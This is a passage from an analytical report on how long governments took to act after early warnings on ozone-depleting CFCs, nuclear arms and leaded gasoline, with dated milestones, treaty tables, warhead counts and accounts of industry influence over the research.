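Andersen and colleagues list the treaty's milestones under the heading "Fast Precautionary Actions". They start with the Vienna Convention in 1985 and count two years to the Montreal Protocol, two more until the protocol came into force, one to London and two to Copenhagen. Governments look quick on these dates, but the count leaves out the eleven years between the 1974 warning and the Vienna Convention, including the whole stall.

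Morris compares the treaty's timing with that of the scientific proof instead of the warning, and says governments started the phase-out "long before the science was certain". This is true of the American spray ban, which came ten years before the Trends Panel's report, but less so of the treaty. By Morris's own account, the role of CFCs was clear by late 1988, little more than a year after the signing.

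A third reason people think the world acted quickly on ozone is that they misunderstand a paper's subtitle. Willi and colleagues, who include Andersen, subtitled their paper "A Case Study of an Immediate Global Response to the Molina and Rowland Warning". The subtitle refers to a simulation of what would have happened if the world had started replacing CFCs in 1975, not to an actual response.

On the other side, Mégie counts from the warnings of the 1970s to the complete phase-out agreed in Copenhagen. He concludes that the treaty was only a partly successful use of precaution, because the decision took so long. Farman was harsher. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* (1990), he attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". In his view, governments did not show that they recognised the seriousness of the problem until March 1989, 15 years after the warning, when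 ministers meeting in Brussels accepted the need for a complete phase-out.

Some of these writers have a personal stake. Marco González, one of Andersen's co-authors, used to run the treaty's secretariat, and Farman had seen his own government resist controls. But they disagree mostly about which dates to compare, and both sides can be right, because governments acted long after the warning but shortly before the proof. Mégie accepts that governments signed the treaty when uncertainty about the hole was greatest, and that waiting may have been rational given what people knew. Willi and colleagues also decline to call the path actually taken unreasonable.

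Sixteen to 18 years is a better estimate than 13 of how long effective protection takes after a warning, because the 13-year count ends at the 1987 treaty, which would have let the problem grow. The treaty is still evidence that governments will sometimes accept costly limits before scientists have proved the cause.

### What brought about the agreement

In 1985 governments could agree only on research, and two years later they agreed to halve CFC production. Benedick disputes that the ozone hole explains this change. He testified that during the negotiations most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. He therefore describes the treaty as preventive action rather than a response to harm.

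The scientific record supports his account of the evidence. Eighteen scientists went to Antarctica between August and November 1986 to explain the hole, and would say only that chemistry involving man-made gases "probably" played an important role. Stronger evidence came in August and September 1987, when research aircraft flew repeatedly over Antarctica. By mid-September their instruments were recording little ozone wherever chlorine monoxide was abundant, according to NOAA, but the researchers did not announce preliminary results until about two weeks after the signing.

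But negotiators may have felt the political effects of the hole even if they left it out of their arguments. News of it alarmed the press, the public and policymakers. IISD says the discovery "spurred on" the treaty, and even Andersen and colleagues, who stress precaution, write that activists, executives and policymakers created the protocol in response to the hole. Benedick led the American side, so he also has some reason to remember the treaty as an act of foresight.

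The hole did not persuade everyone. According to Benedick, the British government still strongly opposed meaningful controls in 1985 and stopped funding the Antarctic research that had revealed the hole. The American chemical industry's trade association made up the shortfall because its members wanted the question settled one way or the other.

The hole probably helped break the deadlock by drawing attention to the problem but contributed little to the treaty's terms. No one can know whether governments would have signed in 1987 without it, and Mégie thinks the question has no definite answer. The hole's influence is much clearer after March 1988. Scientists had proved its cause by then, and governments moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty, as Benedick notes.

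Industry's change of position is more likely to have affected the timing. In September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy announced that it would accept international controls. The chemical company DuPont had founded the Alliance, which represented about 500 American producers and users of CFCs. The concession was limited, since the Alliance objected to large future increases in CFCs, and DuPont told Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis requiring "unilateral regulation". The word "unilateral" suggests a commercial motive, because a treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors and an American law would not.

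DuPont's full reversal came after the treaty. In early March 1988 its chairman was still telling the Senate that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after the Trends Panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. This reversal helps explain why governments could go much further in 1990, while DuPont's earlier change of position helps explain why the United States could push for a treaty in 1987.

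Some CFC substitutes made the 1987 treaty possible, but others resulted from it, so substitutes explain less about its timing than people often suppose. Alternatives for sprays were available by the mid-1970s, which made the 1978 ban easy. HCFC-22, a less harmful refrigerant, was already in production. Another replacement, HFC-134a, had been developed and tested in the 1970s, but no company produced it commercially until after the treaty. Benedick says that the 1987 targets were beyond the best technology then available, and that the treaty encouraged companies to find solutions by making the research profitable. In January 1988, four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. That same month, the telephone company AT&T announced a cleaning fluid made from plant extracts that could replace half the use of one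 major CFC, mostly in electronics, within a year.

Mégie notes that a treaty was also easier because governments had few producers to regulate. But production was just as concentrated during the stall, so this cannot explain why agreement came when it did. The concentration may even have contributed to the delay. Benedick recalls that the European position relied largely on information from a few companies, including Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst, and that company executives served on official delegations. His team once found an official European Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

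The agreement also depended on a dispute within the Reagan administration that could have gone the other way. Late in the negotiations, opponents in the administration tried to reverse the American position and have Benedick dismissed. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped persuade President Reagan to reaffirm his support for strong controls. George Shultz, his secretary of state, later recalled recommending the treaty to him as "an insurance policy". If Reagan had decided differently, the treaty might have come well over thirteen years after the warning, even with the same science.

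### How governments tightened a weak treaty

The negotiators expected to revise the treaty and made this easy. They provided for independent panels of experts to regularly review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology, and governments could then respond to the findings.

An *amendment* adds new chemicals to the treaty and takes effect only after a specified number of countries have ratified it, which can take years. An *adjustment* sets deeper or earlier cuts for chemicals already on the list. Once the treaty's members agree to an adjustment at one of their meetings, it binds all of them without further ratification. Governments used adjustments to turn the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out, and amendments to expand the list from eight chemicals to more than 90.

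Because of this separation, governments did not have to settle the hardest question in 1987. A country that doubted the science could accept a 50% cut, knowing that it would have a say in any decision to go further. Supporters of a phase-out gained a working system of limits and reporting, which they could tighten by changing a percentage or a date. Companies learned that the market for CFCs would shrink, which gave them a reason to invest in alternatives before stricter limits arrived.

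The United States assembled part of its negotiating team late. In an oral history published by ADST, which collects interviews with American diplomats, the chief American negotiator for the article on limits recalled first attending the talks in April 1987, five months before the signing. The negotiator came from the government's trade office, which had no budget for environmental talks, so the State Department paid.

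In their first reports, in 1989, the panels found the original limits inadequate and called for a total phase-out. Governments agreed to one in London in June 1990, 27 months after the Trends Panel had proved that CFCs were responsible. The procedure made that speed possible, but without the proof, or with companies still united against further cuts, it could have left the limit at 50% for much longer.

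## Measuring nuclear arms control from 1945 to 2026

In December 1987, 42 years after scientists had warned of a nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first treaty to abolish a whole category of nuclear weapons. Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone less than three months earlier and went on to tighten it, but the nuclear treaty collapsed in 2019. The nuclear case has a clear start date, but its end is hard to date because each treaty limited only part of the hazard and several have lapsed.

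### Szilárd's attempt to keep fission secret

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, who had fled Nazi Germany for England, thought of a way to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. An element could do so, and perhaps make an atomic bomb possible, if it released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, according to the US Department of Energy's biography *Leo Szilard*. He applied for a patent in 1934. The British War Office declined to keep it secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, which uses Szilárd as a model of acting on a distant danger.

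In 1935 Leo Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected many people to find this "premature to take some action until it will be too late" (Weart, *Scientists with a secret*). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering then. His warning was still plausible, since he was a qualified scientist and had named a cause and a harm.

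The danger became more concrete in December 1938, when chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Szilárd, by then in New York, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming one would happen. In March 1939 their experiments showed that splitting uranium released neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, and physicists in Washington and Britain promised to cooperate.

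The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact against publishing. According to Weart, his team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also feared losing credit and research money to rivals who did publish, and doubted that papers circulating privately in several countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. Most of these were doubts about whether others would comply, and similar doubts later held up the treaties.

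Physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940, about five years after Szilárd proposed it. By then journals had reported that each fission releases two or three neutrons and that uranium-235 is the isotope that splits. Scientists still withheld the discovery of how to make plutonium and the calculation that enough uranium-235 for a bomb could be obtained. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a case study by an AI research institute, credits Szilárd with probably slowing the German bomb project, though that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

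Szilárd also helped to write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. Roosevelt received it on 11 October 1939, and a government committee on uranium met ten days later. The government responded very quickly, but its purpose was to support American research that could lead to a bomb. MIRI adds that the committee does not seem to have caused the American programme to accelerate later.

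### The Franck Report and its forecast

By 1945 the main question had changed from whether a bomb was possible to what would follow it. On 11 June, Szilárd and six other scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, signed a secret memorandum to the secretary of war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), as the memorandum is known, argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning and for an international agreement to control it. Without an agreement, the scientists wrote, the arms race would be "on in earnest not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon.

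They gave enough dates and quantities for a reader to check the forecast:

| Forecast of June 1945 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Other nations overcome the American head start in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years later |
| They draw even in eight to ten years if America keeps working | The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, but its stockpile overtook America's only in the late 1970s |
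| In ten years, a bomb may equal 20,000 tons of TNT | The first test, five weeks later, was about that powerful |
| The arms race is likely to lead to war | No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 |

The forecast was good on the point that mattered most for policy, that a second country would have the bomb within a few years. It underestimated the weapon's power and has so far been too pessimistic about war. The Carnegie Endowment's 2005 retrospective, *Nuclear Time Capsule*, calls the report prescient about proliferation and says the government ignored it.

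Szilárd's views had changed since January 1944, when he argued that the public would not make the sacrifices peace required unless it saw atomic weapons used in the war. The Franck Report argued the opposite, that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement.

The possible start dates for this warning nearly coincide. The Franck Report of June 1945 is plausibly the warning about an arms race. Hiroshima showed the weapon's effects two months later, and an official American committee with scientific advisers endorsed the case for international control in March 1946. Choosing 1945 as the start therefore requires much less judgment than choosing a start date for asbestos or CFCs. The exception is Szilárd's proposal of 1935. Counting from it would add ten years, but it concerned the bomb itself rather than the competition to build more bombs.

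### From the Baruch Plan to the missile crisis

The first proposal for control came within a year, in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, starting with uranium mining. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

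At the time, the United States had about ten bombs and no other country had any. Each side thought going first would leave it exposed. Slow institutions do not explain the failure, because drafting a plan had taken hardly any time.

Seventeen years passed between Baruch's speech and the first treaty to directly restrict nuclear weapons programmes on a wide scale. Pressure to stop testing grew after March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The nuclear powers began formal talks in 1958 but could not agree on how to check for cheating.

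In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks the two governments were close to war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In June 1963 the two sides agreed to set up a "hotline" so that their leaders could communicate quickly in a crisis. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The crisis also increased support for a Latin American plan for a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which became a treaty in 1967.

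The test ban came only nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but five years after talks began. Negotiators in Moscow finished it in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests, where they could not agree on inspections. The United States had asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union had offered three at most. The crisis made both leaders willing to settle for a narrower treaty that left this dispute unresolved.

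### What each treaty limited

The main agreements restricted different parts of the hazard:

| Agreement and year of signing | What it limited | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The spread of weapons to more countries | In force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles | Expired in 1977 |
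| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | Ended in 2002, after US withdrawal |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in 2019, after US withdrawal |
| START I, 1991 | Long-range weapons, to 6,000 counted warheads a side | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range weapons, to 1,550 counted warheads a side | Expired in February 2026 |

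The 1963 treaty is the first restriction, though it reduced fallout more than it slowed the arms race. Governments carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The countries that signed moved their tests underground, while France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere.

The NPT is the nearest thing to a binding agreement. The five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other members promised never to acquire one. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Alliances and cost, as well as the treaty, kept other countries from building bombs.

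SALT I shows that limiting one measure of a danger can let the danger grow in another. It froze the number of missile launchers, but engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, so both countries added thousands of warheads while staying within the launcher limit. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences, which was meant to weaken the motive for building weapons, because if one side had a strong defence, the other would want more missiles to overwhelm it. START I was the first treaty in force to require large cuts in long-range weapons.

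### The lead times and the warhead counts

The table gives the lead times in years, using the dates on which governments signed each treaty:

| Start | Test ban, 1963 | NPT, 1968 | SALT I and ABM, 1972 | Peak of stockpiles, 1986 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilárd's secrecy proposal, 1935 | 28 | 33 | 37 | 51 | 56 |
| Franck Report, 1945 | 18 | 23 | 27 | 41 | 46 |
| Missile crisis, 1962 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 29 |

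Counted from 1945, the first nuclear restriction took 18 years and the binding agreement took 23, compared with four and 13 years for CFCs. In the missile crisis row, only the first column shows a quick response. The world's stockpiles kept growing for 24 years after the crisis.

Estimates of the American nuclear stockpile at the end of 1945 range from two bombs to six. By 1963 the world had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons. The total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to roughly 12,187 by the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). This is 83% below the peak but still thousands of times the 1945 total.

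The peak measures the result of politics rather than the speed of lawmaking, because it is not a legal act. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the vast majority of the decline happened in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended, although officials often credit arms control agreements for it. Some of the largest steps needed no treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later. START I, signed that July, did not take effect until December 1994.

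The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and it is falling only because the United States and Russia are still taking those apart. But the number of warheads in military stockpiles for possible use rose by roughly 130 in a year, to about 9,745, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that tracks armaments. China's arsenal, now about 620 warheads, is growing the fastest.

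### Satellites, inspections and countable objects

Franck and colleagues warned in 1945 that "No paper agreement can be sufficient", since no nation could stake its existence on another's signature. They suggested rationing uranium ore, with agents of an international board living at the mines, or keeping exact accounts of every pound mined. Governments later adopted a version of the second idea. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check the nuclear material accounts of countries without nuclear weapons.

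Measuring the superpowers' weapons required a different method, because the Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, but the Soviet Union refused. Satellites then made permission unnecessary. The United States recovered its first usable satellite photographs in August 1960, and the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites two years later. In their 1972 agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

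The treaties limited what satellites could see. Satellites could spot missile silos, which are large and take many months to build, and submarines leaving port, but a warhead is small enough to store in any guarded building. Negotiators therefore counted launchers in 1972, which left a loophole for missiles with several warheads. The 1963 test ban had similarly left out underground tests, because instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away but could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake.

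The INF Treaty introduced inspections that let each side visit the other's missile bases at short notice, watch it destroy missiles, and station people permanently outside a missile factory. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. START I extended these methods to long-range weapons and added counting rules, which assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors could check how many warheads a particular missile carried.

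After the Franck Report, it took 15 years to get satellite photographs, 27 to get a treaty that relied on them and 42 to get inspections inside missile bases. The delay in getting photographs was technical, but the delay in getting inspections was mainly political, because inspectors could have counted missiles without special equipment in 1963, and Soviet policy on inspection changed only under Gorbachev. No treaty ever covered warheads in storage or Russia's short-range weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues estimate at almost 1,800. Limits on AI raise the same question of what an inspector could count.

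### The end of New START

Verification under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The United States and Russia agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

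In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one more year, without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and American officials wanted one that also dealt with China and with Russia's short-range weapons.

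No treaty in force limited long-range missiles and bombers between 1977, when SALT I's limits on launchers expired, and 1994, when START I took effect. The US Senate never approved the follow-on treaty, SALT II, though Washington and Moscow kept roughly to the old ceilings for much of that time. It is therefore too simple to say, as the Military.com article *After New START* (2026) does, that the two countries are without binding limits on their strategic forces for the first time since the early 1970s. Informal restraint of the kind Putin offered has a precedent, but the world's nuclear stockpiles peaked in the same period.

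On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set no timetable and contained no steps towards limits on arsenals. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks, which may make such talks slightly more likely. But no negotiations are under way in any format, according to the same organisation's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

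As of December 2026, no treaty caps the number of nuclear weapons that the United States, Russia or China may have. The 1963 test ban and the NPT remain, as do bans on placing such weapons in orbit or on the seabed and several regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of whole continents. The NPT is under strain, and its review conference in May was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to SIPRI. A new treaty might take longer to carry out than the last one did, because the American government has cut funding for the offices that would do the work.

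### Why the case has no clean end date

Measuring a lead time involves assuming that action, once taken, lasts. That is a fair assumption for CFCs, because companies that had switched to substitutes had little reason to switch back. But a government that has dismantled warheads keeps the knowledge, and often the plutonium, to build more. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the United States stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled weapons.

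START I is the strongest candidate for an adequate limit. It bound the two countries that owned nearly all nuclear weapons and required them to shrink their long-range arsenals. If it counts as adequate, the lead time from the Franck Report is 46 years to the treaty's signing and 49 years to its entry into force. But the limits in START I and its successors lasted only about 31 years, and they never applied to China, whose arsenal is now growing. If an adequate limit must also last, nuclear arsenals are a censored case, with a lead time of at least 81 years as of 2026.

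The answer also depends on which hazard the warning was about. For the spread of weapons to more countries, 23 years to the NPT is a reasonable figure, and the treaty has mostly held. For the size of arsenals, the figure is 46 years or "not yet". For nuclear war, no date works, because nobody can tell how much of the peace since 1945 came from treaties and how much from deterrence or luck.

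## Measuring the leaded gasoline case from 1922 to 2021

Unlike nuclear arms control, leaded gasoline has a clear end date. In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for ordinary cars. The first known written warning to a government dates from October 1922. It took almost a century for every country to act on that warning, even though it was accurate and companies knew of other ways to get the same benefit.

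### The additive and the first warnings

An engine knocks when its fuel ignites too early, which limits how much power engineers can get from the engine. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of gasoline stopped the knock. Treating a gallon cost about a penny, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005). In 1923, Midgley expected the additive to earn about $36 million a year.

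Midgley knew that lead was not the only option. Two months before the discovery, he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on gasoline mixed with 30% alcohol, and he praised the fuel for burning cleanly and without knocking. But in April 1925, with leaded gasoline under attack, he told fellow chemists that no other material was available. Kovarik quotes company memos that show this was false. The alternatives had drawbacks, since alcohol had to make up 10 to 20% of the fuel and benzene turned out to cause cancer, but oil companies were already selling some of these blends.

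Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* describes a letter that William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to the US Public Health Service on 11 October 1922 about "a serious menace to the public health". Clark reported several very serious poisonings among people making the lead additive and predicted that lead dust from exhausts would hang low over busy streets. His letter is a plausible warning because he named the substance, the harm and the route of exposure before anyone had measured lead in the streets.

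One official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on industry for data. In December the Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked the chairman of DuPont whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. Midgley replied that the danger had been considered, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

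The public learned of the danger in October 1924, when five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of each other. Another 35 had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Workers had already died at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale University, thought the greater danger lay outside the factories. In 1925 he predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. *A 'Gift of God'?* places this remark at a government conference on 20 May, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* places it in a speech on 21 April. Henderson was right about how widely leaded gasoline would be used, since about 90% of American gasoline contained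 lead between 1930 and 1976.

### The 1925 conference and the burden of proof

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called the May conference to bring companies, trade unions and health experts together. He told them at the start that no federal law let his service restrict the additive, even if it proved harmful, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998). Participants had expected several days of talks that would cover alternatives, but they went home after less than seven hours without discussing any.

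Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give up a sure saving of fuel because some animals had died in experiments. Robert Kehoe, a physician General Motors had hired the year before, promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, distribution would stop "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion.

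Kehoe's reasonable-sounding promise put the burden of proof on people who had no data and no money to collect any. Nriagu points out that proving any harm from the additive would take a long time, and the public would bear the risk meanwhile. Henderson wanted the opposite rule, that nobody could introduce such a substance until it was proved harmless. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, asked how anyone could control a poison across a whole country.

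According to Rosner and Markowitz, most of the public health experts thought it unfair to ban the additive without definite proof of harm, and sided with neither Henderson nor Hamilton. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales should have revealed some poisonings if there were any. That was weak evidence of safety, because lead builds up in the body over years. Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, and days earlier he had privately agreed with a colleague that lead had no place in the human body.

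Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee of university scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 men in Ohio, comparing drivers and garage workers who had used leaded gasoline with others who had not, and with factory workers exposed to lead dust. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that regulations controlled its use. Sales resumed that June.

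The committee had left open whether leaded gasoline was safe. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further studies, but Congress never did. The committee had also relied on industry data for a crucial estimate. One member calculated street-level exposure from an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. When independent researchers measured city air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than this estimate implied.

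### Kehoe's control of the evidence

Industry had influenced the research from the beginning. General Motors paid for the first government study of exhaust fumes, by the US Bureau of Mines. By August 1924, the contract gave Ethyl the right to approve the results before publication. Officials avoided the word "lead" in their own letters. The day after the fifth refinery worker died, the bureau reported no danger to the public.

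From 1926, Kehoe had close to a monopoly on data about lead and health for about 40 years, as *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes. He was medical director of Ethyl and also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that the lead industry had built for him. The industry paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe argued that industry should pay for the follow-up studies the committee had requested, and the Public Health Service agreed.

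Kehoe held that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body excretes what it takes in, and that lead is harmless below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood for adults. He first compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same factory who did not, and found lead in both groups. When critics objected that the second group had breathed the same air, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, but they ate from dishes with lead glaze. Both comparison groups had absorbed lead from human sources, so Kehoe mistook contamination for a natural level. His comparisons also could not reveal any harm that lead did to both groups being compared.

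Such research can mislead even when the researcher is sincere. Other scientists could have caught the error by repeating the work independently, but hardly anyone else had funds to study lead. The government treated the question as settled. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl's gasoline, which the commission called "entirely safe" for the public as a motor fuel.

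### Patterson's measurements of 1965

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was trying to calculate the age of the earth from the lead that forms as uranium decays in meteorites, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, which let him measure much smaller amounts of lead than Kehoe could.

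In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that, without human activity, air would contain 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. City air contained at least one microgram, about 2,000 times as much. He also estimated that the average American carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. He argued that the level Kehoe called "normal" was typical but not natural.

These figures measured exposure, not illness. Patterson inferred that such a large increase must be doing damage that doctors could not yet detect. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper, called him "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Patterson then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university tried to get him fired.

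Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966, and Patterson's testimony helped persuade officials to take low doses seriously. But the National Academy of Sciences did not confirm the warning in its 1972 report on airborne lead. The Academy left Patterson off the committee that prepared it and had employees of DuPont and Ethyl help write the text. The report found no conclusive evidence that lead at the levels common in air raised the amount in people's blood.

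### Needleman's study of children's teeth

In 1979, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published the first widely influential evidence of harm to ordinary children. They collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren because teeth store lead for years, whereas blood shows mainly recent exposure. They then compared 58 children whose teeth contained much lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. The high-lead group scored about five points lower on an IQ test, and none of 39 other factors the researchers examined explained the gap. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, also reported more behaviour problems in children with more lead in their teeth.

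Industry called a difference of five IQ points insignificant. Needleman and Gee reply in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, that a shift that large across a whole population would roughly double the number of severely handicapped children and halve the number of exceptionally gifted ones.

In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. Advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually dismissed the accusation. The National Institutes of Health followed with a second inquiry in 1991, after a suggestion from a law firm that represented Ethyl. Kovarik reports that it vindicated Needleman's methods and conclusions, though Kovarik is firmly on his side. The case against lead no longer depends on the 1979 paper. Researchers who pooled seven long-term studies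 in 2005 found that children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about six IQ points lower than those with less than one.

### The American phase-down

American regulators acted six years before Needleman published. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three other pollutants by 90%, and General Motors chose to do so with the catalytic converter, which uses platinum to clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so cars with converters needed unleaded fuel. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and no longer profited from the additive. Its choice of the converter split the industrial opposition, as DuPont's change of position did on CFCs.

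The EPA required stations to sell unleaded gasoline for the new cars, but older cars could have kept burning leaded fuel for many years. A second rule, justified on health grounds, was meant to reduce the lead in all gasoline. Bridbord and Hanson, two recent graduates in their first jobs at the agency, did much of the drafting. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009), they recall that a lobbyist for an additive manufacturer offered one of them a better-paid job. They also had trouble finding scientists willing to support them in public. An environmental group sued, and judges ordered the agency to decide within 30 days.

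The EPA issued the rule on 6 December 1973. It required refiners to cut lead from an average of 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 in 1975 and 0.5 in 1979. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and three judges threw the rule out as "arbitrary and capricious". In 1976 the full appeals court restored it, holding that the Clean Air Act was meant to prevent harm and did not require proof that harm had already occurred. This reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had established in 1925.

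The agency lowered the limit to 0.1 grams in 1986, and a ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. Small aircraft and racing cars remained exempt.

### Europe and the rest of the world

Germany limited lead in gasoline in 1972, slightly before the United States, and tightened its limits in 1976. Britain, home to a major producer of the additive, acted more slowly. In April 1983 a royal commission recommended unleaded gasoline for all new cars, and the government agreed within half an hour. An effective public campaign and an approaching election had made it difficult to refuse. Germany then supported the British proposal because it wanted catalytic converters to protect its dying forests. The European Community required its members to offer unleaded gasoline by 1989, and banned most leaded gasoline in 2000.

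Some countries acted slowly despite good evidence from abroad. New Zealand began its phase-down in 1986, 14 years after the first American proposals. Wilson and Horrocks (2008), in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, found that officials there had insisted on a national survey of blood lead first, with the support of the additive's supplier, Associated Octel. Needleman and Gee report that former Octel executives bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep those countries buying the additive.

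Leaded gasoline was still on sale in 117 countries in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helped start a campaign to end its use. The campaign gave technical help and invested in refineries. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded gasoline in 2006 and Algeria in 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

### The fall in children's blood lead

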